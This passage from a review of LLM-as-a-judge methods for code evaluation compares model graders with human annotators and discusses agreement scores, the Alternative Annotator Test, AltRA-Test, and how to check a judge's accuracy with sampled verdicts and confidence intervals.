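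This matters for tie-breaking because a tie-breaker grades only the items that other graders disagree on. These results don't show that a model settles such disagreements better than another person would, and He and colleagues recommend that people keep handling them. A model can still help by looking for an input that makes the disputed program fail. A person can then run the program on that input. One of OpenAI's reviews of SWE-Bench Pro similarly divided the work between agents and a researcher.

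### Did newer models do better?

He and colleagues repeated the comparisons with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and with two methods that combine several model verdicts, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury (a later version of SWE-Judge). No model or method agreed with the median better than the original study's best model in more than four of the nine comparisons. On readability, the three newer models scored between 0.17 and 0.19, below the older Mistral Large's 0.28. CodeVisionary scored 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, both at least as high as the held-out person's score. But SE-Jury scored −0.04 on the reasons for a change.

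The newer models used the original studies' prompts word for word, so differences in prompting don't affect the comparison. But those prompts had worked best for older models, and others might have improved the newer models' results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also have successors by now.

To rank many judges, the paper proposes a single score called *Human-Ceiling Agreement*. On each item, it takes the average distance between the judge's rating and the people's ratings. It compares this with the distance between people's own ratings and with the distance for a scorer who picks ratings at random, each as often as it usually occurs.

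score = Σ w × (random distance − judge's distance) / Σ w × (random distance − human distance)

The weight w is the random distance minus the human distance, or zero if people are further apart than random ratings would be. A score of 0 means the judge is no better than random, and 1 means it is as close to people as they are to each other. If three people all give a 5 on a five-point scale whose ratings are used equally often, the weight is 2. If they give 1, 3 and 5, the weight is zero and the item does not affect the score. Contested messages make up half the data on why a change was made but carry only 17% of the weight, and GPT-4 scores 0.87 there.

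The score works badly on readability, where human raters' alpha is only 0.23 and their ratings are hardly closer to each other than to random ones. Several judges score around 1 or higher, with intervals that mostly overlap, but this is weak evidence that they can recognize readable code.

All three data sets concern summaries, commit messages or readability, not program correctness. Several scores for a summary can be defensible, so a median of opinions may be the best target available. But an incorrect program usually fails on some input, and evaluators can check a model's grades against that evidence. The results therefore apply more directly to grading readability or maintainability than to grading correctness.

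### Where models match people

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, comes to a more favorable conclusion. Three expert developers labeled 60 review comments as identifying a known bug, making some other valid suggestion, or being noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same label as the majority of experts on 71.7% of the comments, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 48% to 75%.

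Those two figures are not a fair comparison, for the reason He and colleagues give, but the paper also applies a test that is. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for data that at least three people have labeled:

1. Remove one expert and, for each comment, count how many of the others that expert matches and how many the model matches.
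2. Find the share of comments on which the model does at least as well as the expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract an allowance from the expert's share, because people cost more. The model wins if its own share is significantly higher than what is left.
4. Repeat this for every expert. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

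The result depends on the allowance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat none of the three experts at an allowance of 0.2 or below, two at 0.3, and all three at 0.5. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the model can replace an expert when cost is considered. With an allowance of 0.3, however, a model can pass even if the expert does better on 30% of comments and the model on only 10%, given enough comments. The result therefore supports the claim that the model is good value, which is weaker than the claim that it grades as well as an expert.

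The three models used as judges in that study also differed greatly in strictness. In one set of comments by a GPT-5-mini reviewer, GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% as useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 74.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 36.6%. Yet according to all three judges, reviewers caught more known bugs when they could revise their own comments, whichever model the reviewer was built on. A single judge may therefore be good enough for comparing two systems, even if its rating of each system is unreliable on its own.

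*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that needs no fixed group of graders. The test repeatedly draws at least three human grades per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much disagreement rises. By default, the rise may be at most 10% when three grades are drawn, and less when more are drawn, because one replacement then matters less. About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, or in 95 when each model used the best of five prompts. Because the best prompt was chosen after seeing the results, the second figure is somewhat inflated, and the first is the safer guide for someone with one prompt to try.

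*ProjDevBench* (2026) compared a model's judgments of whether generated projects broke stated requirements with the majority judgment of several annotators, and found an accuracy of 85.2% and a kappa of 0.71. Comparing each annotator with the majority of the others would show whether a single human does any better than the model.

### Checking a model that grades alone

When a model does all the grading, confidence in a study's results depends on how well that model was checked, and these checks are often small. *CodeChat-Eval* used one open-weight model to judge whether a coding model had carried out a requested revision, such as removing all comments, and another to judge whether the request made sense for the code. Two of the authors checked 100 judgments from each and found the first judge 75% accurate (Wilson interval 66% to 82%) and the second 91% accurate (84% to 95%). The first judge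 could be wrong anywhere from about one time in six to one time in three. Narrowing its margin to plus or minus 5 points would take about 290 checks.

An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the judge's errors were wrong passes or wrong fails. The judge's pass rate on the sample would be 25 points too high if all 25 mistakes were wrong passes, and 25 points too low if they were all wrong fails. It isn't safe to assume either direction. GPT-4-turbo was too lenient with Java code from other models, while *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that model judges reported errors more often than human experts did.

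*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a stronger check of a model that decided whether reported security flaws matched known ones. Two doctoral students independently judged 50 of the reports without seeing the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the model on 48 (a 95% interval of 87% to 99%). Both of the model's mistakes were matches it wrongly rejected. The researchers then reviewed every match the model accepted in the study and found one error. Reviewing all the acceptances is practical when they are rare, and it leaves only wrong rejections to estimate from a sample.

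The check covers only the model and prompt that the evaluators tested. In the research that *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews, code judges' verdicts change with the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt. Evaluators should therefore fix all three before the check, and repeat the check if a provider replaces the model during grading.
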